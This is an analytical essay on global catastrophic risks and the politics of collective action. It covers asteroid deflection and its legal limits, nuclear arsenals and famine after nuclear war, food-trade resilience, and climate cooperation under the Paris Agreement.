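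New telescopes will find many more asteroids. De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, list the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, NASA's NEO Surveyor and Roman space telescopes, and the European Space Agency's proposed NEOMIR. They expect tracking to become the bottleneck. A small asteroid is bright enough to see only while it is near the Earth, and it may fade before anyone can work out whether it will return and hit.

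One good telescope can discover an asteroid for everybody, but tracking it takes observers in several parts of the world. Tracking combines their observations, so if one country doesn't take part, the estimate of the orbit is less certain but the system still works.

### Pushing one off course

NASA's Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) was the first attempt to move an asteroid. On 26 September 2022 a 550-kilogram probe hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, at 6.6 kilometres per second, according to *The Astronomical Hub* (2026). Dimorphos circles a larger asteroid, Didymos, and neither threatens the Earth. Choosing an asteroid that orbits another made the result easy to measure. *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) explains that astronomers had already timed the orbit precisely from the eclipses that occur when one body passes in front of the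 other.

Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to orbit Didymos before the impact and about 32 minutes less afterward, as Greenwood (2026) reports in *First Images Reveal Results of NASA's Asteroid-Smashing Mission*. The orbital period seems to have kept changing slightly for some weeks, and *Gravitational scattering of ejecta in the Didymos system* (2025) rules out the gravitational pull of the debris as an explanation.

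For a nearly circular orbit, a small push along the direction of travel changes the period by three times the proportion by which it changes the speed:

ΔP/P ≈ 3 × Δv/v

The impact shortened Dimorphos's orbital period around Didymos by 4.5 per cent, so its speed changed by 1.5 per cent. Dimorphos orbits at about 17 centimetres a second, so the change was about 2.6 millimetres a second. If Dimorphos has a mass of about 4.3 million tonnes, the probe's own momentum accounts for roughly a third of that change. The rest came from rock that the impact blasted backwards, which pushed the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket.

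Such a small push needs years to take effect. An asteroid orbiting the Sun is displaced by about 3 × Δv × t, where Δv is the change in its speed and t is the time before the predicted impact. A change of 2.6 millimetres a second, made ten years ahead, moves the asteroid about 2,500 kilometres. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a single DART spacecraft could deflect an asteroid like Dimorphos from a course towards the Earth's centre only if it struck more than 25 years ahead. With less warning, the defenders would need several spacecraft or a heavier one.

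ESA's Hera probe reached the pair in November 2026 to inspect the damage. ESA's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) reports that the crater spans one face of Dimorphos, which is now tumbling. Greenwood adds that hundreds of boulders surround the two asteroids. Hera is due to move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027. Koplow had argued that a collision works only on a fairly solid body of a few hundred metres at most. Hera's images weaken the solidity condition, since Dimorphos lost a face and still moved as one body. But the tumbling suggests a second strike on the same asteroid would be harder to plan.

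China is preparing its own deflection test for 2030 or earlier, according to the law professor Jonathan Wiener and the lawyer Chase Hamilton in *Interplanetary Risk Regulation* (2025). If the test succeeds, two states will have shown that they can move an asteroid.

### Why one state might pay for everyone

DART cost NASA about $325 million, Hera cost about €360 million, and the budget for NEO Surveyor is more than $1.2 billion. These are small sums for a large state. James Green's 2018 article *Planetary Defense* cites the Torino Scale, which astronomers use to rate impact threats. On that scale, impacts that could end civilisation happen once every 100,000 years or less often. If such an impact cost the United States one year's output, about $30 trillion, the expected loss would be up to $300 million a year, nearly enough to fund a DART mission every year.

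The survey has since removed most of that risk by showing that the big asteroids it has found will miss. If it has found nineteen in twenty, the expected loss falls to about $15 million a year, which would justify spending on telescopes but hardly on a spacecraft kept ready to launch. If astronomers found a large asteroid on a collision course, the United States could avoid a near-certain loss of tens of trillions of dollars for perhaps a few billion, so it would gain even by paying for the whole mission alone.

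A large state has much less reason to pay for defence against smaller asteroids. Green cites an average of one impact like Tunguska or Chelyabinsk every 300 years. The United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface, so it can expect one on its own territory about every 15,000 years. Wiener and Hamilton point out that larger countries are more likely to be hit and so have more reason to act. Once astronomers know roughly where an asteroid will land, most states able to deflect it will find that it will not hit them. They might still act for prestige, for practice or out of decency, but they would no longer be protecting themselves.

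### Where a partial deflection lands

Pushing an asteroid mostly changes when it arrives. The Earth travels its own width along its orbit in about seven minutes, so a small change in timing moves the impact point, and a large enough change makes the asteroid miss. As the push builds up, the predicted impact point moves along a line across the globe known as the risk corridor. A mission that pushes the asteroid too little leaves the impact point further along that line.

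Suppose the line is 12,000 kilometres long and runs from west to east through countries A, B and C, with 4,000 kilometres in each. The asteroid is due to land at the 5,000-kilometre mark, in B. To make it miss the Earth, the defenders must push the impact point 5,000 kilometres west or 7,000 kilometres east. If they push west but move it only the 2,500 kilometres of the DART calculation, the asteroid lands in A, which was safe before they launched.

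Suppose that an impact would kill 3 million people in A, 1 million in B and 100,000 in C, which is mostly desert. Each mission has a 6 per cent chance of failing completely. The westward mission has a further 4 per cent chance of moving the impact point only as far as A. The eastward mission needs a bigger push and has a further 14 per cent chance of moving it only as far as C. The table shows the expected deaths.

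| Choice | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mission | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Push west | 120,000 | 60,000 | 0 | 180,000 |
| Push east | 0 | 60,000 | 14,000 | 74,000 |

Pushing the asteroid either east or west is far better than doing nothing. Country A wants it pushed east, country C wants it pushed west, and country B has no preference. Pushing it east would kill fewer people on average, although that mission is twice as likely to leave the asteroid on course for the Earth. If A owns the rocket, it will push the asteroid east, but a fourth country would have no stake in the direction and may prefer the westward mission because it is cheaper.

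Wiener and Hamilton expect people along the line of possible impact points to resist having the risk moved on to them, even briefly and for the common good. They also point out that the law makes a state liable for damage on Earth, regardless of fault, if it tries to deflect an asteroid and fails to divert it completely, but does not oblige any state to help. These rules discourage reckless missions, but also discourage capable states from rescuing others.

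### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within 12 hours, observers in Arizona, Japan and Australia had measured its position, and three monitoring centres, two in Europe and one in the United States, then found that it might hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). Farnocchia (2026), in *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*, estimates that it is about 61 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city.

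The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1 per cent on 27 January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a voluntary group of observatories and space agencies endorsed by the UN General Assembly, sent the UN its first formal warning. The estimate peaked at about 3 per cent, and after late February observers ruled out an impact on the Earth.

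When an asteroid is going to miss the Earth, astronomers expect its estimated chance of impact to rise and then collapse. If the asteroid could pass anywhere along a stretch of space 100 Earths wide that includes the Earth, the chance of a hit is about 1 per cent. If better observations cut the stretch to 33 Earths and the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3 per cent. When further observations leave the Earth outside the stretch, the chance drops to zero. Wiener and Hamilton worry that withdrawn warnings will make the public sceptical of later ones.

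By mid-February only the largest telescopes could see the asteroid. IAWN kept observers informed of one another's plans so that they could check results independently without wasting scarce telescope time. The measurements that settled whether it would hit Earth came mostly from European and American instruments in Chile and Hawaii, so a few rich states did nearly all the work at the end. The asteroid still had about a 4 per cent chance of hitting the Moon until NASA's James Webb Space Telescope found it again in February 2026. De Wit and colleagues calculated that it will miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometres. No telescope on the ground could have seen it before 2028.

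That gap would have mattered if the threat to the Earth had lasted. *2024 YR4* (2026), a search for the asteroid in older images, concluded that 2028 would have been too late to prepare a deflection mission. Governments might have had to start building a spacecraft when the chance of impact was 3 per cent. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG), the space agencies' counterpart to IAWN, exists to advise on that decision, but its advice is not binding. The odds of impact fell before any government had to decide.

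The possible impact points in IAWN's warning ran from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. India was the only major space power along that path. If the asteroid had been on course to hit Earth, most of the countries at risk would have depended on missions that only other countries could launch.

### Nuclear devices and the law

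A nuclear explosion may be the only way to stop an asteroid that is very large or detected very late. The favoured method is to set off the device a short distance away, so that the heat vaporises part of the surface and the escaping vapour pushes the asteroid aside. Nobody has tested this method. Blowing the asteroid apart instead might only spread radioactive fragments over several impact sites.

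The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans its parties from setting off nuclear explosions in space. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans its parties from stationing nuclear weapons there, though Koplow thinks a device sent straight at an asteroid might not count as stationed. Treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones go further. On Koplow's reading, the one covering Latin America would seem to stop its members even from asking another state to use a nuclear device against an asteroid for them. Some of those members lay under the path of the asteroid 2024 YR4.

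Koplow proposes that the UN Security Council use its emergency powers, which can override earlier treaties. *Exoatmospheric Plowshares* (2019), his longer article on the subject, includes a draft resolution. The Council would authorise named states to act and could limit the number and type of devices. The resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, Russia, China, Britain or France.

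Green agrees that a nuclear mission is probably unlawful under present treaties but doubts that the Council would act in time. He proposes a narrow treaty exception for a large asteroid that scientists have verified and most independent experts think needs a nuclear response. A new body of all or nearly all states, with independent scientists taking part, would decide when the exception applies.

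A third view is that the legal limits don't matter, because no government would obey a treaty if doing so threatened its survival. Green reports that Russia has indicated it would probably "launch first, litigate second". He accepts that the law should not require states to let themselves be destroyed, but fears that they will use asteroids as a pretext to build new warheads or put weapons in space.

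For an asteroid that would certainly devastate the whole world, the dispute probably matters little, because all five permanent members would be in danger and none would have much reason to use its veto. For a regional threat, such as one to the three countries in the example, a permanent member off the line could block a mission or bargain over it at no risk to itself. Green's body might avoid the veto, but if every state on the line had a say, agreement could take just as long. Launching first also has a weakness, because a state would want to test the device years beforehand, when it would have no emergency to excuse the test.

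### Deflection as a weapon

A state that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could in principle push one towards it. Wiener and Hamilton trace this worry to a 1994 article by the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro. They add that an accident, perhaps during asteroid mining, could have the same result. Their possible remedies include slowing the development of precise methods, keeping the technology from spreading, and preparing secret countermeasures. Each would also make it harder to deflect an asteroid that threatened the Earth. Controls would also be hard to enforce on a method that needs little more than a heavy spacecraft.

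For now an asteroid would make a poor weapon. The attacker would need a suitable rock already passing close by, years to work and very accurate control, but DART moved its target further than most forecasts had predicted. Astronomers elsewhere might well notice the new course in time for another state to push the rock back. Nuclear devices built for asteroids are a more immediate danger, because they would also work against people. Protection from misuse depends on restraint by every state able to move an asteroid.

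### Who can act and who should be asked

With enough warning, the United States can slightly deflect an asteroid on its own, and China may soon be able to. Only a few states have both the warhead and the deep-space rocket that a nuclear mission needs.

The people with the strongest claim to be consulted are those living along the line of possible impact points, especially those whom a partial deflection would newly endanger. Which countries lie on that line depends on the asteroid's orbit and the date of impact, not on wealth or rockets, and will differ for the next asteroid. States might therefore find it easier to agree now, before any of them knows whether it will be at risk, on how to choose the direction of a push and how to compensate a country hit after a failed one.

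## Nuclear war and the loss of sunlight

Smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could darken the sky much as a large asteroid impact would. Preventing such a war depends on restraint by the nine states that have nuclear weapons. The other 180 or so have little say, yet the smoke could ruin their harvests too. Some countries could hedge alone against the hunger that would follow, provided they grow plenty of food in ordinary years.

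### Two large arsenals and seven small ones

SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and available for use. Russia had about 4,400 of the usable warheads and the United States 3,700, together 83 per cent. China had 620, France 290, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

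The world total of nuclear warheads peaked at over 70,000 in the 1980s, according to *Extinction of the human species*, a review of threats to humanity's survival. It has since fallen by more than four-fifths, and nearly all of the reduction was in American and Soviet or Russian warheads. Treaties between the two powers explain part of the fall. In 1987 they agreed to scrap all their medium-range ground-launched missiles, and in 1991 to cut their long-range weapons. They also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons under parallel promises in 1991, without a treaty.

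Their last agreement was New START, signed in 2010, which limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. It did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons, so both countries could comply while keeping stockpiles of around 4,000. The treaty was probably more valuable for the information it provided. Each side told the other how many missiles it had and where, and sent inspectors to check. The Covid-19 pandemic interrupted the inspections in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Like the two countries on the Great Lakes, each side could respond to cheating by breaking the limits itself.

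### After New START

The treaty expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to go on respecting its main limits while the two countries negotiated a successor, but Donald Trump declined, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American government wanted a new agreement that included China. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that China's delegate dismissed such talks as an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift its responsibilities onto others. (He meant the United States, though SIPRI's count puts Russia slightly ahead.)

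On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met in Shenzhen for 80 minutes. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which their countries had already declared with Britain and France in 2022, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They have not begun to negotiate about numbers of nuclear weapons.

A third party makes such a negotiation harder. Suppose the United States wants at least as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia wants at least as many as the United States. Both can have this only if China has none, and China won't disarm. But a government that only wants enough warheads to retaliate after an attack doesn't have to match anyone. If Washington took that view, it could sign another two-party treaty with Moscow while China's arsenal remained by far the smallest of the three.

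Arms Control Today proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Other states could check part of a freeze by counting missile silos with satellites, but they could not see how many warheads each missile carries without inspections like those under New START. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that the treaty's end also removed the official figures on deployed American and Russian weapons from public view. They expect that new warheads will soon enter the world's stockpiles faster than the two powers dismantle old ones.

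### Keeping the number of possessors small

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is meant to stop more states from acquiring these weapons. It recognises five nuclear powers, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a weapon before 1967. They may keep their weapons but must pursue disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return they may use civilian nuclear technology.

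The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). India, Pakistan and Israel, which all have nuclear weapons, never joined. South Sudan has not joined either, but it has no nuclear industry. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the UN's total still includes it.

Nearly every government belongs to the treaty, but it depends only on those that could build a bomb. SIPRI notes that any state with a civilian nuclear industry can produce the fissile material, and about thirty states run nuclear power stations. If one of these left the treaty and built a weapon, its neighbours might well follow. Saudi Arabia's crown prince has said that his country would match an Iranian bomb.

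The great powers have done most of the work of enforcing limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on its military protection, to give up their weapons programmes. States that sell nuclear equipment restrict their exports. The IAEA can refer a state it suspects of cheating to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of the five recognised nuclear powers vetoes them. Sanctions did not stop North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006.

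Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked the country again in February 2026. SIPRI judges that the first attacks set back non-proliferation because they ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring. In September 2026 the IAEA voted to take Iran's alleged breaches to the Security Council. In response, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader urged the authorities to consider leaving the treaty and to build the "necessary" deterrent. Diao and Shadati (2026) reported this for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *Iran's Assembly of Experts Calls for Review of Withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a law on withdrawal once the leadership decided, according to the Russian newspaper Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026). A state has to give only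 three months' notice to leave the treaty.

Members without weapons complain that the five powers have not kept their side of the bargain. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 failed to agree on a final document, as the previous two had. The immediate cause was that the United States insisted on a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, and Iran refused. But Flatoff and Kimball say the five powers also worked together to remove specific commitments about their own arsenals from the draft. In 2017 many of the discontented states adopted a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. No state with nuclear weapons has joined it, so it has not removed any warheads.

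### Soot, sulphur and harvests

Countries far from a nuclear war would suffer mainly because of its fires. Burning cities would produce soot, which sunlight heats and lifts into the stratosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. Winds would spread the soot around the world, and it would block sunlight for years. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose in this way and lasted for months. But those fires each produced at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot, and the mildest war that modellers usually consider would produce 250 times as much.

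The most widely quoted estimate of the resulting hunger comes from a 2022 paper in *Nature Food* by Lili Xia and colleagues. They ran a climate model with six different amounts of soot, used the results in models of crops and fisheries, and calculated how much food each country would have once its stores ran out. The first five rows of the table are for wars between India and Pakistan, and the last is for a war in which bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Britain, France and Germany.

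| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Deaths from the bombs (millions) | People without food after two years (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 | 255 |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 | 926 |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 | 1,426 |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 | 2,081 |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 | 2,512 |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 | 5,341 |

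Calories from the main crops fall by 7 per cent in the mildest case, by up to half with 47 million tonnes of soot and by about 90 per cent with 150 million tonnes. The worst war leaves four-fifths of the model's 6.7 billion people, the world population in 2010, without food.

Today's arsenals are too small for some of these wars. India and Pakistan together have about 360 warheads, fewer than the 500 in the fifth row. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress commissioned, suggests that a country would more plausibly use about half its arsenal than all of it. For India and Pakistan, half is about 180 warheads, which falls between the first and second rows. Half the usable American and Russian warheads would be about 4,050, close to the last row, but the Academies' scenario for a war between major powers has only 2,000.

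Every nuclear state except Israel and North Korea has at least the 100 warheads used in the mildest scenario. If Xia's team is right, restraint by the United States and Russia alone would therefore prevent only the worst famine, and all seven of these states would have to hold back to prevent a famine that could kill hundreds of millions. Arms cuts also reduce hunger by a smaller proportion than they reduce weapons. The fifth scenario uses 89 per cent fewer weapons than the sixth but leaves only 53 per cent fewer people without food.

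Cooling would hurt farms at high northern latitudes most. In the model, 27 million tonnes of soot reduces calorie production by 30 to 86 per cent in the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and North Korea, but by less than 10 per cent in India, Pakistan and Israel, not counting damage from the bombs themselves. The larger powers would thus lose much of their own food in a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, so they have a selfish reason to help prevent one.

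Volcanoes can also darken the sky. A large eruption puts sulphur gas into the stratosphere, where it forms droplets that reflect sunlight and fall out over a few years. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, crops failed in New England, and farmers there sold animals they could not feed. Tambora cooled the Earth less than any war in Xia's study would. Eruptions of its size happen roughly once or twice in a thousand years, and nobody can prevent them. Much larger eruptions are far rarer, and model estimates of the cooling they would cause range from a degree or two to about ten. The estimates vary mainly because it is uncertain how large the droplets in a very dense cloud would grow, and larger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner.

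### How much soot?

The main scientific dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts Xia's estimates with those of Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, who predict that there would be less soot, that it would spread less widely, and that the outcome would be milder. The Los Alamos team simulated a city fire and found that most of its smoke would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Critics replied that the simulated district, based on a suburb of Atlanta, contained much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city.

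The National Academies did not do their own modelling or choose between the two sides. Their review lists what nobody has measured well, including how much fuel modern cities contain, whether rubble burns like standing buildings, how much of the smoke is black soot, how high the plume rises and how much rain washes out. Separate fires might merge into a firestorm, whose strong updraught would carry smoke higher, or might spread like a grass fire. Historical city fires are a poor guide because building materials and fire safety have changed. These uncertainties multiply at each step from bomb to harvest. The death figures in the table assume the amount of soot in the first column, which could be several times too high for the number of weapons.

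*Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) examines the damage that soot and nitrogen oxides would do to the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Skin cancer and sunburn would increase in the longer term, but they would do much less harm than the explosions and the loss of food. The extra ultraviolet light might also slow the recovery of crops after the soot cleared, but few studies have examined this.

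### What a large food producer can do alone

A country's first protection is its stored food. World cereal stocks equal roughly 30 per cent of a year's use, and China holds about half of them. If harvests fell by 90 per cent and grain use stayed the same, the stocks would last about four months.

Grain stocks would last longer if people ate the grain now fed to animals. People directly eat a little over two-fifths of the world's cereals, and much of the rest goes to animals, fuel and industry. If the harvest fell to 10 per cent of normal and grain were reserved for people, the yearly shortfall would be about 32 per cent of normal use instead of 90, so the same stocks would last eleven months. If the harvest fell to 50 per cent, the world would still have enough grain for people to eat as much of it as they do now, provided countries shared it.

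Xia's table already assumes that countries divert to people half of the animal feed that people could eat. This keeps the United States adequately fed in the milder scenarios, but not in the severe ones. Ending all household food waste, about a fifth of food, would save another 260 million people in the worst war.

The table also assumes that each country gives as many people as possible the 1,911 calories a day they need to survive, and gives the others nothing. If a country had food for only 60 per cent of its people at that level and shared it equally, everyone would get about 1,150 calories and most would eventually starve. Equal rations save lives while the shortage is mild, but would be fatal in the worst scenarios unless new food arrived. No government is likely to ration as the model assumes, so actual deaths could exceed its totals.

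New food could come from sources that need little sunlight. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* describes balanced diets for a world with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, based on "resilient foods" such as seaweed, cold-tolerant crops, sugar made from plant fibre, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. The diets look feasible in theory, but they depend on how much industry, energy and trade survive, which is one of the study's main uncertainties.

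*Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines the harsher case of a United States that can grow nothing outdoors, catch no fish and buy nothing from abroad. In its analysis, survival depends on whether the country can start producing food in factories before its stored food runs out. A country that had already built a few such factories, or at least tested the designs, would save months.

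### When exporters stop selling

Most of the famine in Xia's milder scenarios comes from the assumption that trade stops. If people shared the world's food equally, everyone would have enough for normal activity with 5 million tonnes of soot, even if animals still ate their usual feed. If households also halved their waste, everyone would have enough for normal activity with 16 million tonnes. With no waste and all edible feed going to people, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes, the case in which the table shows 2.5 billion people without food.

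Exporters have stopped selling in much milder conditions. In late 2007 India restricted exports of ordinary rice to keep it cheap at home, and Vietnam and other exporters followed. Importers rushed to buy, the Philippines most visibly, and within about six months the export price of Thai rice had roughly tripled, even though the world's rice harvest that year was a record. The price began to fall in the spring of 2008, once Japan said it was willing to release imported rice from its stores and before it had shipped any.

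Each export ban made sense for the government that imposed it because it kept food cheap for its own voters. But it also raised prices abroad, which gave the next exporter a reason to do the same. After a nuclear war the shortage would be real, and the pressure to ban exports would be far greater.

In this example, a large producer and an importer each need 45 units of crops a year for their people. The producer normally grows 100 units, feeds 35 to animals and exports 20. The importer grows 25 and buys 20. If both harvests fall by 40 per cent, the producer has 60 units left. It can feed its people by cutting animal feed to 15 units and ending exports. The importer has 15 units, a third of what it needs. If the producer fed no crops to its animals, it could export 15 units, which would double the importer's food but leave it a third short.

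*Import dependence and per capita production are main determinants* (2026) finds much the same pattern in a model of food supply after production losses. How well a country maintains its supply depends mainly on how much food it imports and how much it produces per person.

Half a dozen exporters supply most of the world's traded wheat, so their promise to keep selling would protect many importers. But several of them, including Russia, Canada, Ukraine and the United States, are at the latitudes that would cool most, and some would be combatants in a large war. They could keep the promise after an eruption like Tambora's or a small regional war, but they would have nothing to sell after a war between the United States and Russia.

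### Islands that could feed themselves

Australia is the main exception in the worst of Xia's scenarios. If its trade stopped, wheat would provide almost half of Australians' calories, and in the model, cooler weather reduces wheat yields there only slightly or even raises them. New Zealand also does better than most countries. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island states as refuges from such a catastrophe and found Iceland, Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the most promising too.

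*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* looks for the smallest area of hardy crops that could feed New Zealand if all its trade ended, including trade with Australia. Wheat and carrots together need the least land. But New Zealand's current production of hardy crops would fall 26 per cent short of feeding everyone after a war that caused no cooling, and 71 per cent short if 150 million tonnes of soot cut yields by 61 per cent.

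Those figures leave out milk and meat, which make up most of what New Zealand's farms produce. Wilson and colleagues earlier calculated that the country's food exports contain 3.9 times the energy its people eat, and would still contain about 1.5 times as much if they fell by 61 per cent. New Zealand would therefore have enough food as long as its farmers could still produce it and move it to the cities.

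That would take diesel for tractors and milk tankers. New Zealand closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all its refined fuel, and Australia imports most of what it uses. Both also buy machine parts, pesticides and medicines from the northern countries most likely to be at war. They could store fuel, or prepare to make some from oilseeds. Refugees would probably come, as Xia's team expects, and feeding them would use up part of the surplus.

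Countries that import much of their food have fewer options. A country that imports half its grain would need to store half a year's consumption to replace one year of imports, or two and a half years' consumption to replace five, and more if its own harvest fell. Japan or a Gulf monarchy could afford that. Most poorer importers could not, and would need richer states to pay for grain stores in the importing countries before a war, so that later export bans could not cut off the supply.

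## Climate change and deliberate cooling of the planet

Every country emits greenhouse gases, which do their damage over decades, whereas a nuclear war could ruin harvests within a year. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) expects current policies to warm the world by 2.8°C by 2100, according to a reprint of its summary on the blog Desdemona Despair (*UN Emissions Gap Report*, 2026). That much warming would be a disaster for many hot or low-lying countries. Whether it became a global catastrophe would depend partly on tipping points, levels of warming beyond which a change such as the loss of an ice sheet continues by itself.

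Governments can limit warming by cutting emissions, which requires many states to act, or by reflecting some sunlight back into space, which one state could do for the whole planet, even if others objected.

### How far the largest emitters could get

Emissions cuts follow the summation rule, so a few states can cut no more than their own share of the total. According to the European Commission's EDGAR database, China emitted 29 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases in 2024, the United States 11, India 8, the European Union 6 and Russia 5, or about 59 per cent together. These figures leave out deforestation, so they are slightly too high for these five and too low for countries like Brazil.

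UNEP now accepts that warming will pass 1.5°C. On its most ambitious remaining path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. Global emissions on that path fall 45 per cent below their 2025 level by 2035 and 69 per cent by 2040. The table shows how deeply different groups would have to reduce their own emissions to make these cuts alone, if everyone else's emissions stayed level.

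| Who cuts | Share of emissions | Cut needed by 2035 | Cut needed by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China and the United States | 40% | impossible | impossible |
| The five largest emitters | 59% | 76% | impossible |
| The G20 economies | 77% | 58% | 90% |
| Every country | 100% | 45% | 69% |

The smallest group of countries that can meet the target therefore grows as the target tightens. Five emitters could in principle meet the 2035 figure, but they could not meet the 2040 figure even if they emitted nothing. Warming stops only when the world's net emissions of carbon dioxide reach about zero, which requires nearly every country to take part, or others to remove from the air whatever the rest emit. At an optimistic $200 a tonne, removing 5 billion tonnes a year would cost $1 trillion a year.

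### Free riding and leakage

If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide, a country that suffers 10 per cent of the damage saves itself $20 by not emitting a tonne, and one that suffers 1 per cent saves $2. A government that counts only its own losses will stop cutting emissions once cutting another tonne costs more than it saves the country, although the world would gain from every cut that costs less than $200.

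Increases in other countries' emissions also offset some of a group's cuts, partly because polluting production moves abroad. In addition, when the group burns less oil and coal, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion compared 25 economic studies in 2014 and found that increases abroad offset an average of 14 per cent of a group's cuts, or 6 per cent if the group charged importers for the carbon in their goods. At 14 per cent, the five largest emitters would have to cut by 88 per cent by 2035 rather than 76, though the offset would probably be smaller for so large a group. In January 2026 the European Union began to apply such a charge to imports including steel and cement.

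Countries also have self-interested reasons to cut emissions, because clean energy has become cheap and imported fuel can be risky. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 per cent this year, to 38.2 billion tonnes. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and countries would have reason to build much of that without any treaty. Part of the fall is probably temporary, since the conflict with Iran has cut oil use. The paper also finds that clean energy isn't yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline, and it expects total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing land, to rise slightly, to 43.3 billion tonnes.

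### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement of 2015 aims to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Each member must set its own emissions target, submit a new one every five years and report on its progress. The agreement does not oblige members to reach their targets, though other members can criticize those that fall short.

The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026. It had also left in November 2020, and rejoined three months later under a new president. This time Donald Trump has ordered it out of the 1992 convention on which the agreement rests as well. Iran, Libya and Yemen signed the agreement but never ratified it, and nearly every other state belongs. Under the summation rule, other states' cuts still work without the United States, but its departure puts a ninth of the world's emissions outside the agreement and gives the remaining members a reason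 to question bearing the cost of their own cuts.

About two-thirds of countries have submitted new emissions targets. UNEP estimates that meeting them in full would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, at most a third of the 45 per cent cut on UNEP's path. *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*, published by Eco-Business, reports UNEP's estimate that national plans would lead to 2.6°C of warming, only 0.2°C less than current policies. Every five years of emissions at today's level add about 0.1°C to peak warming.

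### Six players and a shared disaster

Governments often describe 2°C of warming as the threshold for danger. If a real threshold existed, staying below it would be a threshold good, and fear of crossing it might get states to cut emissions when the agreement's rules can't. Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested this in 2008 with groups of six students. Each student had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds, without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything. Five of the ten groups reached €120.

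A player who gives €20 in a group that succeeds keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average, so at a 90 per cent risk success is far better for everyone. Milinski's team also ran the game with lower risks. At 50 per cent, giving nothing is worth €20 on average, the same as succeeding, and one group in ten reached the target. At 10 per cent, giving nothing is worth €36, and no group reached it. The failures at the lower risks are therefore unsurprising, but the five at 90 per cent are harder to explain, since those groups could have expected to keep more money by reaching the target.

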